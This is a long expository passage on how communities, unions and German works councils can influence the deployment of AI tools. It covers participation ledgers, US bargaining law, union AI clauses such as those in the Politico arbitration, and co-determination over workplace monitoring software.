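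The proposed remedies try to attach consequences to what people say. The most detailed is in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026), which describes a "participation ledger" that software can read and outsiders can audit. Suppose a disabled resident reports that a city's planning tool keeps proposing squares with steps and no ramps. The ledger gives the report a number and links it to whatever the city changes in response. It also stores a test that compares the tool's proposals before and after the change. The city reruns the test on each new version to check whether a supplier's update has brought the problem back.

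The plan also includes "capability vouchers", which let authorised community representatives limit or pause a feature, or require it to pass certain tests before use. "Participation credits" pay people for as long as the tests they contributed remain useful.

A community body that sets the tests for an AI tool would control the threshold for deployment, and its choice of test could determine whether the tool is approved. Suppose a fraud detector screens 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 1,000 are cheating. It catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 1,980 people. The supplier can truthfully advertise a 2% error rate, yet 71% of the people the tool flags are honest. The tool would pass a rule that it may flag no more than 3% of honest claimants, but fail a rule that most of the people it flags must be cheating. Claimants are at least as well placed as the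 supplier to choose between these rules.

Thresholds don't help people who would object to the system however accurate it was. In Allegheny County, a body with power only over error rates could have demanded a more accurate score, but it couldn't have acted on the complaint that the score penalises poverty. To do that, it would have needed the power to reject the score at any level of accuracy, which amounts to a veto. Giving a small panel a permanent veto would raise the same problem as giving one to hospital staff, because other residents couldn't vote the panel out. San Diego avoids this by leaving the decision to elected members, who must make it again every year.

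Paying participants addresses an injustice. Petty said she was "beyond exhausted" after years of unpaid campaigning in Detroit, while the officials on the other side drew salaries. Paid places would also attract people who can't afford to give up a day's wages. But paying people doesn't oblige anyone to listen to them, and participants who depend on an agency for income may be slower to criticise it. Mushkani also warns of coercion and gaming. A fund that the agency doesn't control would reduce the risk that participants hold back criticism. It could also pay for staff, which Oakland's commission needed more than fees for its members.

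Pandey and Saxena's objection is the hardest to meet with a ledger. They expect an institution that improves its records without changing what counts as a valid comment to filter out the same demands as before, only more precisely. The ledger suits a request for ramps, which leads to a change and a test, better than a demand such as "Don't buy this," which leads to neither. Designers could add a category for refusals and require the institution to publish a reasoned answer to each one before it signs a contract. This would meet part of the objection, because Pandey and Saxena want agencies to document demands not to deploy and object only to records that carry no obligation.

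Nobody has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani derived it from the published materials of four urban planning projects, which mostly described participation in narrative form and seldom linked a contribution to a particular change. He checked that the data format was workable and set out how to evaluate the rest in future deployments. The vouchers bind an institution only if it has accepted them in its policies or contracts.

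In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) object that communities can usually respond to a technology only after it has harmed them. This concern fits San Diego, where the council acted in time to stop further misuse but three years after the contract began. They look for an alternative in Detroit's food sovereignty movement, which wants residents to control their own food supply.

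Pandey and Saxena advise community groups to spend less effort on improving consultations and more on securing ordinances, conditions in public contracts and rights to see records. This is sensible advice for dealing with a police department or a county agency, which has an elected body above it, but patients of a private hospital have no such body to appeal to. They might do better to press the public insurer that pays the hospital, which could require the hospital to set up a patient panel and publish replies to its recommendations as a condition of payment.

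## Collective bargaining over AI

Patients at a private hospital may have no one who can make the hospital respond to them, but if its nurses have a union, the hospital must negotiate with that union. Collective bargaining goes further than a patient panel because it leads to a contract the union can enforce. But it gives staff a say over an AI system only if the law or an existing contract requires the employer to negotiate about that system.

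### What American employers must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers in the United States to bargain in good faith with their employees' union over wages, hours and working conditions, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the act. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer usually may not change any mandatory subject until it reaches agreement with the union or the talks reach a genuine deadlock, called an impasse. The employer must also give the union relevant information on request.

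Neither side has to make concessions. If bargaining reaches an impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, as the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* explains, though the union can ask the board to decide whether the impasse was real. Unions usually respond to a bad final offer by striking, but most American contracts forbid strikes while they are in force. So a union that learns of a new AI system during a contract can argue about the system and delay it, but often can't stop it.

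A clause already in the contract is much stronger, because the employer can't change it without the union's consent until the contract expires. If the contract bans keystroke logging, the union has a veto over it until then.

The law also distinguishes between bargaining over a decision and bargaining over its effects. If an employer must bargain over a decision to automate, the union can suggest other ways to save money before anyone loses a job. If the employer must bargain only over the effects, the decision stands, and the union negotiates severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs.

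The main precedents are two U.S. Supreme Court cases. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's to save on labour costs, and the court held that the manufacturer should have bargained over the decision. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a company ended its contract to provide services at a nursing home and dismissed its employees there. The court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of its decision but not over the decision itself.

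*Artificial Intelligence in Creative Professions Is the New Subcontracting* (Kyriakoudes, 2024) argues that replacing unionised staff with AI resembles the subcontracting in *Fibreboard*, so employers must bargain over the decision. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, also treats the subcontracting cases as a possible guide to whether employers must bargain over automation. The comparison is strongest when the software does the same job for less money. An employer can reply that software isn't another group of workers, or that it bought the system to offer something new.

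Later rulings distinguish between decisions made mainly to cut labour costs and those made mainly to change the direction of the business, and many AI projects do both. An insurer that replaces claims handlers with software saves on wages and may also start paying claims on the same day. No board ruling has settled how the test applies to AI. In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge over a video-game company's use of an AI voice, but some unions have withdrawn novel cases because they feared that President Trump's appointees to the board would set a bad precedent.

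The law is clearer about AI that manages people than about AI that replaces them. Scheduling software affects hours, which the National Labor Relations Act lists as a subject of bargaining. Monitoring software resembles workplace cameras, and Foley's *National Labor Relations Board Makes It Difficult for Unionized Employers* notes that the board has repeatedly held that employers must bargain over using cameras to observe employees.

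### When the contract doesn't mention AI

If a contract does not mention AI, the employer must still bargain over any change in a mandatory subject, unless the change is minor or the union has given up its right to bargain over it. Employers often argue that the union gave up this right in a management-rights clause, which lists matters that managers may decide alone. A typical clause might let managers "determine the methods and equipment of work". Whether this covers software that scores every phone call depends on how strictly the board reads the clause.

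The board has changed its mind about this twice in recent years. In 2019 it adopted the contract coverage test, under which it asks whether the plain language of the contract covers the employer's action, according to the NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*. The call-centre employer would have a decent chance of winning under that test. In December 2024, in a case about cameras that a company had installed without bargaining, the board went back to requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, as the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* describes. The employer would then probably lose, because a clause about equipment doesn't clearly give up the right to bargain over surveillance.

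The test may soon change again. In August 2026 the Senate gave Republicans a 3–1 majority on the board, which by tradition needs three votes to overturn a precedent. *A New NLRB Majority*, an analysis by the law firm Taft, predicts that the board will restore the 2019 test once a suitable case arrives. The new majority overturned its first precedent in September, on a different subject, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Unions are therefore taking a risk if they rely on a contract that doesn't mention AI or monitoring. A clause that names either one would protect them under both tests.

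A union that hears about a planned change and doesn't promptly ask to bargain can also lose its right to do so. This is one reason unions want guaranteed notice of new systems.

### Clauses that unions negotiate

Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center has compiled an inventory of technology provisions from more than 500 union contracts. She told the journalist Malone that unions have negotiated over technology for decades but that recent agreements are more specific about particular systems. Some contracts protect employees from blame for an automated system's errors, and others prevent employers from using productivity gains to increase workloads. The provisions come from health care, manufacturing, transport and government, as well as film and news.

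Advance notice is the most basic protection. AFSCME's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), training material from a large public-sector union, offers a strong version, under which monitoring "will not be implemented, expanded, or modified without prior notice and bargaining". The word "modified" matters because a supplier can add a feature to software that staff already use. Allwork.Space reports that Microsoft's agreement with workers at its video-game company ZeniMax also requires notice and bargaining, but only for certain AI systems.

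Information clauses save the union from having to guess what to ask for. In *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) advises its branches to demand an "annual list of digital technology used and personal data collected" and recommends a joint technology committee of union and management. A committee can discuss a tool before either side has taken a public position on it, but its role is only consultative unless the contract lets it delay a purchase.

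Union contracts can ban a use of technology outright or only require employers to consider workers' views on it. In 2024, Accenture staff who work on Google products won a ban on keystroke monitoring, according to Fortune (2024). The same contract requires Accenture only to consider workers' feedback about software tools in good faith. Protections against job loss also vary widely. The dockworkers' contract on the US East and Gulf coasts prohibits fully automated equipment, while the Culinary Union in Las Vegas accepted that technology might eliminate jobs and negotiated higher severance pay.

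An audit right would let the union, or an expert it chooses, test a system rather than only read about it. A few contracts give workers a more limited right to see, correct or dispute the data a system holds about them. Workers can use this right to catch errors in their own files, but a union would need results for the whole workforce to find out whether a tool consistently underrates part-time staff.

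The inventory shows what unions have won but not how many workers these provisions cover. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025 and published the results in Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Of those surveyed, 38% knew of at least one provision on automated management or surveillance in their contract. Notice was the most common, at 23%, followed by an explanation of how the employer would use data, at 18%. Only 12% reported a right to correct data.

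About 20% of members said their contract had none of these provisions, while 38% reported at least one and 42% didn't know. These figures don't quite support Hertel-Fernandez's conclusion that most members believe they have no such provision. The true share with a provision could be well above 38%, since some members who didn't know may have one, or it could be lower, since members may misremember. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier were more likely to report a provision (51%) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%), so many of these clauses are probably older rules about monitoring, not responses to the latest AI.

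Members who reported a provision were more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work. The clauses may have given them that input, or unions with engaged members may be better at securing both. Unions that had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have a provision, which suggests that employers don't always agree to these clauses readily.

### A scheduling tool under a strong contract

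Suppose a grocery chain wants software to predict hourly sales and assign shifts to match. Such software is common. In an earlier survey by Hertel-Fernandez, 34% of American workers said automated systems set their schedules. One of the chain's stores has 120 unionised staff, whose contract requires 60 days' notice and bargaining, access to information, a joint committee and an audit after six months. It also prohibits tracking employees' phones.

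The chain writes to the union 60 days before the planned start. The union asks what data the software uses and what it is meant to achieve, and learns that the software gives the most hours to people who can work at any time. This rule was the supplier's default setting, and nobody at the chain chose it.

The joint committee then runs the software on last year's sales. A cashier who looks after her children in the evenings would drop from 30 hours a week to 19, and the company health plan requires 25. Thirteen of her colleagues would also fall below 25. The union proposes that everyone who now works at least 25 hours keep at least 25. If the 14 people need an average of four more hours each, the proposal adds 56 hours a week to the schedule. The chain had expected the software to save 200 hours a week. It would still save 144, and the chain agrees.

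The supplier also offers a feature that uses phone locations to record who is late. The contract rules this out, so the chain would need the union's consent to switch it on. Six months later, the audit checks whether an update has changed how the software shares out hours. If the cashier's rota shows 21 hours, she can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If managers reject it, the union can take it to an arbitrator, a private judge both sides have accepted, who can order back pay.

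The union would have had less influence if the chain had refused the 25-hour minimum. After bargaining to an impasse, the chain could have started using the software without the minimum, because the union contract requires bargaining but not agreement. The notice also came late. The chain had to notify the union in writing 60 days before first using the software, and by then it might have signed a three-year contract with the supplier. The union could change the configuration and the rules of use, but it had little chance to argue that the store didn't need the software. To have that chance, it would need a clause requiring notice before procurement.

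### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists formed a union in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that "substantively materially impact job duties" or could lead to layoffs, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

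The company then introduced two tools without giving notice. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage, without human editing. The other wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers, citing the journalists' work, and no editor reviewed the reports. The arbitrator found that the company had broken the contract's terms on notice, bargaining and oversight, and that both tools had made errors and so fell short of newsroom standards.

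The union won a clear victory, but it took nearly two years. It filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025. According to the NewsGuild, Politico shut down both tools as a remedy in May 2026, 21 months after the convention ended. The ruling could not undo errors that readers had already seen, so its main value is that other publishers now know what can happen if they ignore such a clause.

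This account comes from the winning side, though it quotes the arbitrator at some length. The outcome depended on unusually good contract wording, since a clause that required only notice would have given the union no ground to object to the quality of the summaries. The oversight requirement also benefited readers, who had no part in the negotiations.

### Hollywood's AI clauses

Film and television writers won contract clauses on AI through a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work, which protects writers' credit and pay. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if material they give them came from AI. They also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use generative AI. The contract doesn't ban AI from film-making, and it leaves open whether studios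 may train AI on writers' scripts.

The contract ran until May 2026. Negotiating the next one gave both sides a scheduled chance to revise rules they had written less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

Similar clauses have spread to other film workers. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes an agreement covering about 10,000 film and theatre workers in British Columbia and the Yukon who belong to Local 891 of the stage and screen union IATSE. Employers must consult the union before they deploy an AI tool, and employees aren't liable if a tool they were asked to use infringes copyright. The union borrowed some of the wording from other IATSE locals, so it didn't have to strike over each provision.

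### Refusals in Ontario and British Columbia

Unions elsewhere in Canada have had less success. Ontario's hospital workers are not allowed to strike, so when talks fail, an arbitration board writes the disputed terms of the contract. In the Politico case, by contrast, the arbitrator applied terms that both sides had already accepted. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked such a board to require hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI, in a contract covering 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. The board refused on 17 August 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

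The board reasoned that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover changes related to AI. That partly helps the union, which can quote the board if a hospital later claims that AI falls outside the article. But OPSEU wanted to be told about every planned use, including uses that a hospital might not regard as a technological change. The contract expires in March 2027, so the union can soon try again.

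According to Phan Nay, unions for dockworkers, health staff and teachers in British Columbia have all reported that employers refuse to negotiate about AI. The fullest account concerns the British Columbia Institute of Technology, a polytechnic. Starting in October 2025, its faculty and staff association proposed adding AI to the contract's language on technological change, setting up a joint committee, and requiring disclosure of AI tracking and human review of AI decisions about hiring or discipline. The institute rejected these proposals, saying that AI was changing too fast. The union gave way because AI wasn't among its top priorities, and it ratified a contract in May 2026.

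The union's decision shows an ordinary weakness of collective bargaining. Unions negotiate all terms together, so members who need a pay rise now may reasonably trade away protection from a system their employer hasn't bought yet.

### Why employers resist, and what unions answer

The institute's vice-president for personnel, Chris Hudson, said the pace of change made it "impractical for employers and unions to agree" on wording. His concern is understandable, since a chatbot policy can go out of date within months, but rapid change also makes it riskier for staff to wait. Hudson suggested the subject might come up again in three to five years, and an employer could deploy several generations of AI in that time.

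Crystal Braunwarth, who represents both Local 891 and the province's union federation on AI matters, accepts that her union's clauses need "a revamp" but says they still work. A clause tends to last longer if it regulates what a system does to people. For example, a rule that no software may discipline an employee without human review doesn't depend on how the software works.

Employers also object that nobody can define AI. This is a fair criticism of a clause like the one OPSEU wanted, which might require a hospital to send a notice every time a spelling checker was updated. Local 891's contract defines terms such as machine learning and generative AI, which helps, but suppliers can change the technology or the label. Politico's contract applies only when AI materially affects job duties. That excludes trivial tools, but the parties can still disagree about which effects are material. Either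 approach seems better than no clause, because an arbitrator can settle the doubtful cases.

The most serious objection is that employers lose flexibility. An employer that has to bargain may miss a chance to cut costs, while a rival without a union doesn't have to wait. Rob Atkinson, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, says that union limits on AI would slow wage and economic growth, and that Congress should improve programmes for displaced workers instead. A ban on all automation could easily slow growth. A 60-day notice period is a much smaller burden, and Politico would have lost less by waiting 60 days than it did by building two products it had to shut down.

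Some evidence suggests that employers also gain from negotiating. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* draws on four case studies, with interviews at a private employer, a public employer and three unions. Through these unions, about 30,000 people in Italy, Ireland and the United States have gained some protection for their jobs when employers adopt AI. The study found that managers learned from workers what made a deployment succeed, and that both sides benefited from talking openly. It recommends agreements that are broad enough to outlast particular tools and built where possible on existing labour laws and earlier technology agreements.

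The employers and unions in these cases had mostly found a way to cooperate, so the cases can't show what happens when an employer is forced to bargain. The interviews were also with representatives, who have a stake in calling their own agreements a success, but the study still found that union leaders may need outside help to design adequate long-term protection against job losses. It recommends describing AI in a contract as "a tool, not a replacement" as a starting point, but that wording doesn't guarantee anyone's job if the employer later needs half as many people to use the tool.

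### Proposals to widen bargaining

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the labour movement, wants Congress to make collective bargaining easier to obtain. Its main proposal, in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026), is the PRO Act, a bill that would increase penalties for employers that break the law to keep unions out and let arbitrators settle a first contract when talks fail. Arbitration could matter a lot for AI, since even Politico's successful union took about three years to get a contract. The House of Representatives passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not.

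The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also supports a bill to strengthen bargaining rights for public employees. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover these employees, and in some states they have very few bargaining rights. The paper suggests that Congress could clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. That would be the simplest change and could spare unions years of litigation over whether an AI system is more like a subcontractor or a new line of business. But it would help only workers who have a union, roughly one in ten in the United States.

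Across the nine industries for which Hertel-Fernandez had data, union members tended, if anything, to be less likely to report contract provisions about automated management or surveillance where more workers reported these practices. In retail, for example, few union members have such provisions even though the tools are common. Better clauses for existing unions won't reach most workers in such industries.

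EPI therefore also mentions sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate with employers across a whole industry and the resulting agreement can bind companies that have no union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* both propose this. The Roosevelt Institute also proposes industry standards boards, which usually bring together representatives of workers, employers and the public to set minimum conditions. Either method could give every warehouse worker in a state 60 days' notice of new tracking software, so companies would have less reason to fear that a competitor could skip it.

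An industry-wide agreement is less useful for judging a particular system. It can require hospitals to test a triage tool before using it, but the negotiators won't know whether a given hospital's night shift has too few nurses to check the tool's results. The hospital's staff will know, but without a union or an elected committee, they still have no one to represent them in discussions about the tool.

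## Works councils that can withhold consent

In Germany, an employer needs the consent of its elected works council before it introduces most AI systems that record what individual employees do. This right, called co-determination, gives employees the strongest formal voice in wide use, and it applies even where no union negotiates for them. If talks fail, the employer has to wait for a neutral board to decide, whereas an American employer may usually act alone.

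Employees decide whether to elect a council, as Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains. The share of private-sector employees with a council fell from one in two in 1996 to one in three, according to a study by an institute close to employers, cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, a news-agency report from September 2026.

Councils may not call strikes. Their bargaining power comes mainly from the matters on which the employer can't lawfully act without them.

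### What the Works Constitution Act requires

German works councils get their rights from the Works Constitution Act. Section 90 gives them only a right to be consulted about planned changes to working procedures, including the use of AI. The employer must tell the council about these changes in good time and discuss the effects on staff early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan.

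*Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel et al., 2026), adds that the employer must hand over the documents it has but needn't write new ones. A council may therefore learn little about how a supplier tested its product if the employer never asked the supplier.

Section 80(3) lets the council bring in an expert at the employer's cost. The council normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) describes this as a presumption that nobody can rebut, so an employer can't refuse on the ground that a council member already understands AI. The two sides must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the fee. If they don't,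 the council can ask a labour court to override the employer's refusal, but the employer can cause some delay by disputing the fee.

Most disputes about AI concern section 87(1) no. 6, which requires the council's consent to technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Despite this wording, courts apply the rule to any device that an employer could use to monitor employees, even if it doesn't intend to. Since most office software logs who did what and when, most AI systems qualify. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the right also covers systems that an employer installed before the council existed. Employees who dislike a system can therefore elect a council and demand negotiations over it.

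Sections 94 and 95 also require the council's consent for general criteria for assessing staff and for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. The 2021 reform made clear that the guidelines need consent when an employer uses AI to draw them up. This gives job applicants some indirect protection, because somebody outside management has to approve the guidelines behind a hiring filter. But the council answers to current employees, who may care more about their own promotions than about outside applicants' chances of being hired.

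If the two sides can't agree on a matter that requires consent, either can take it to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair or have a labour court appoint one. The chair votes only if the first vote is tied and a second is held. The board must weigh the interests of both the business and the employees, and its decision takes the place of an agreement. The employer pays the board's costs. Either side can challenge the decision in court within two weeks if it thinks the board has exceeded its powers.

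Covington warns that if an employer goes ahead without consent, a labour court may stop the roll-out or suspend a system already in use, and may find that staff didn't have to follow instructions based on the system.

### What a council can and cannot block

The council's power varies greatly with the kind of decision.

| What management wants to do | What the council can do | If the council objects |
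|---|---|---|
| Introduce software that could monitor individuals | Withhold consent | Management waits for an agreement or a decision by the conciliation board |
| Set criteria for assessing, hiring, transferring or dismissing staff | Withhold consent | Management waits for an agreement or a decision by the board |
| Introduce AI that gives management no data about individuals | Obtain information and give its views | Management may usually go ahead |
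| Dismiss one employee | Give its views first, and object on certain grounds | Management may go ahead, but often has to keep the employee on while she challenges the dismissal in court |
| Cut many jobs or introduce entirely new working methods | Negotiate over the plan and demand compensation | Management may go ahead with the plan, but the board can set the compensation |

Suppose an insurer with 200 staff plans to replace 80 claims handlers with software. It must inform the council and negotiate over whether, when and how to make the cuts. If those talks fail, the conciliation board can mediate, but it can't forbid or reduce the cuts. It can only impose a social plan, which sets severance pay and other compensation, and the plan must not endanger the remaining jobs. If the insurer skips the negotiations, the people it dismisses can sue for compensation. Courts disagree about whether a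 council can get an injunction to delay the dismissals.

The council still has some indirect influence over the job cuts. The claims software will almost certainly log the work of the 120 people who remain, so the insurer needs the council's consent to introduce it. The council could offer to consent quickly if the insurer promises not to dismiss anyone for two years. The board couldn't order the insurer to make that promise, and an insurer able to wait might refuse.

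### Private ChatGPT accounts and later rulings

On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg labour court issued the best-known ruling on the limits of co-determination over AI. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global medical technology manufacturer had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT at work voluntarily, through private accounts they paid for themselves. It also published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for an injunction to prohibit the use of ChatGPT and remove the guidelines.

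The court refused. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser, so the court saw no risk of surveillance by the employer. The court also rejected the council's claims under the provisions on staff conduct and on health, according to an article on LexBlog.

The ruling applies to a narrow set of facts. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses that the employer had supplied no AI infrastructure. If it had bought company accounts, an administrator could probably have seen who used them and how often, and the council would have had a strong claim. An employer could try to avoid its council by having all staff use private accounts, but it would lose control of its confidential data. bayme vbm's *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), a model agreement from Bavarian metal and electrical employers, lists the public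 version of ChatGPT among the tools staff may not use.

In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment cases, ruled on a headset system that let managers listen to shop employees' conversations. It held that this was monitoring that required works council consent, even though nobody recorded the conversations. But the right to give or withhold it belonged to the company's central works council, because the company ran one system for all its shops. The staff of a single branch may therefore have little direct say over a product that head office introduces everywhere.

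According to Gehrmann and colleagues, a regional labour court in Hesse ruled in December 2024 that section 87(1) no. 6 doesn't let a council force an employer to agree on data protection rules. Councils often ask for such rules, for example on where an employer stores personal data and when it deletes them. The employer must still obey data protection law, but a council that wants stricter rules has to persuade management to accept them. The line between data protection and performance monitoring won't always be clear, because deleting a recording protects privacy and also prevents a manager from using it to judge someone's performance.

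In January 2026, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an agreement is void if the works council's chair signs it without a vote of the council (*Germany's Top Labor Court Invalidates Collective Agreements Signed Without Works Council Vote*, 2026). An employer that relies on the chair's signature alone may later find that it never had the council's consent.

### A meeting assistant, from first notice to signed agreement

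Meeting assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, which can write the minutes of a video meeting, are a common source of conflict. The law firm CMS says in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that such features are useful but that councils often react defensively to the label "artificial intelligence".

Suppose an engineering company wants an assistant that records meetings, summarises them and lists who agreed to do what. Management tells the works council and hands over the supplier's description. The council asks for an expert, who tests the product. She finds that it stores how long each person spoke, and that a manager could ask it which team members had contributed least. Management says it never planned to do this, but it still needs the council's consent because the assistant could monitor people.

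Both sides then write drafts. Management bases its draft partly on bayme vbm's model, and the council wants the company to introduce the assistant in stages.

| Clause | Management's draft | The council's draft | Signed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Roll-out may begin during the talks | No use before an agreement | A pilot with two volunteer teams under an interim agreement |
| Recording | The organiser decides | Everyone present must agree | Anyone present may have the recording stopped |
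| Speaking times | Visible to team leaders | Switched off | Switched off |
| Assessing staff | Banned, except where management suspects misconduct | Banned without exception | Banned, except for suspected serious misconduct and with a council member present |
| Storage | Twelve months | Two weeks | Three months |
| Updates | Covered by the agreement | New features stay off until the council agrees | Features that analyse individuals stay off until the council agrees; others need only notice |
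| Checks | A yearly report from management | Access to settings and logs | Access to settings and logs, but not to transcripts |

The clause on the start date matters because bayme vbm's standard wording lets an employer introduce a system provisionally while negotiations continue, although the model text also lists alternatives, such as deadlines. If the council accepted the standard wording, management would have little reason to hurry, and staff would get used to the assistant before the two sides had agreed on its limits. The two sides are closer on the assessment of staff. bayme vbm itself suggests a ban on monitoring performance, so they mostly disagree about exceptions.

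By June, only the misconduct exception and the storage period remain in dispute. The council and the company take the exception to a conciliation board with two members from each side and a retired judge in the chair. The chair's compromise ties 2–2 in the first vote and passes 3–2 in the second, when the chair also votes. After the Hesse ruling, the council probably can't make the board decide how long the company stores recordings, so it accepts a wider pilot in exchange for a three-month storage period.

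The whole council then votes, and the chair signs. The agreement binds the company directly, so an engineer can rely on it in court if her manager uses a transcript against her. Either side can cancel it with three months' notice, but the rules on monitoring stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

The council had less influence over the purchase than over the settings. The company needed the council's consent to introduce the assistant, but it could have signed the purchase contract in February without that consent. It would then have had to pay for a product it couldn't yet use, which is a good reason for an employer to talk to its council before buying.

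### Deutsche Telekom's agreements

*Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, by Virginia Doellgast and Nell Geiser for Equitable Growth, describes the arrangements at Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company. In the mid-2010s the company's works council spent eight months studying how new digital tools would affect the workforce. It then negotiated a series of agreements that require management to consult the council before buying new technology. The two sides assess the risk to workers and decide together whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate its terms.

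Management also draws up a "digi-road map" of planned projects, so the council can discuss their effects on jobs and service before anyone chooses a product. One joint group reviews how the company analyses data about employees, and another checks AI systems against agreed ethical rules. Other agreements restrict supervisors' access to individual performance data and require them to use it for training rather than discipline.

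Some of the results are encouraging. Call-centre workers could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information during calls. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes. Under a 2024 agreement, software builds a roster from employees' preferred shifts. Managers told the researchers that service scores had risen and that fewer customers had to call back about the same problem.

The case shows that a large company can work under these rules, but not that the rules caused the better service, because there is no similar company without them for comparison. Geiser is also research director of an American telecommunications union, which has an interest in a favourable account. Deutsche Telekom is also unusual because its council had the resources for an eight-month study and negotiated alongside a strong union, Ver.di.

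The agreements also favoured some workers over others. Under one from 2010, the company should use automation first to reduce subcontracting. This gave employees enough job security to cooperate with automation, but it moved much of the risk to subcontractors' staff, who couldn't vote for the council.

*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (*Work and Occupations*, January 2026) compares what councils did to influence AI tools at three German information and communications companies, in order to investigate the conditions under which workers gain influence. The same act covers all three companies, so the comparison is well suited to finding out what councils need besides legal rights. Three companies from one industry are too few to show how often councils succeed, and employees in this industry probably understand the technology more easily than most workers do. Deutsche Telekom's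 history suggests that councils need time for research and early access to plans.

### Delay and agreements that go out of date

Germany's national employers' federation, the BDA, wants to limit these rights. In September 2026 the Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported its complaint that co-determination dangerously slows the introduction of new work equipment. The federation wants deadlines for negotiations and, in urgent cases, the right for employers to act provisionally without the council's consent or a board decision. Its president, Rainer Dulger, said companies were losing orders and falling behind on digitalisation, which would eventually lead to job losses.

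The metalworkers' union replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and need more power (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *IG Metall*). Covington says the governing coalition also wants employers to introduce AI faster while respecting co-determination, and has left employers and unions to develop proposals. In December the two sides agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but could not agree on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

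The employers have a reasonable complaint about time. Under bayme vbm's model, a voluntary mediation body has a month to meet and another month to find a solution before the dispute can go to a conciliation board, which is a long wait for a software update. But a right for employers to act alone in urgent cases would be easy to abuse, because almost any product launch can look urgent. It would also turn consent into something close to consultation, because a system that people already use is hard to withdraw.

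Deadlines would do less damage if missing one sent the dispute straight to the conciliation board. The act already lets a company and its council set up a standing board, which would save them from spending weeks choosing members for every dispute, without changing who decides.

Agreements that name a product can also go out of date within months. The usual solution is a framework agreement, which sets general rules and leaves details to short annexes on particular systems. Neither side can force the other to sign one. The CHRO Association advises employers to negotiate about categories of use instead of named products. It also recommends that a single team coordinate all the talks. Otherwise, one site's strictest terms may become the standard everywhere.

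Choosing the categories is difficult. bayme vbm's model uses the AI Act's definition of AI, which is so broad that the model's list of permitted tools includes spelling and grammar checks. The model also requires a separate agreement for every system that needs the council's consent. Most AI systems do, so the framework alone wouldn't save much negotiation, and most of the time saved would come from the clause on provisional roll-out. Categories based on what management can learn about people would probably work better. Management might only have to notify the council about a translation tool that keeps no personal records, but would need a separate agreement for any tool that ranks employees.

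Updates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Under bayme vbm's model, an existing agreement normally covers them. The employer doesn't have to report security fixes but must report new modules, and it needs a new agreement if an update fundamentally changes something that requires consent. This is sensible, except that the employer may install a disputed update while the two sides argue about whether the change is fundamental.

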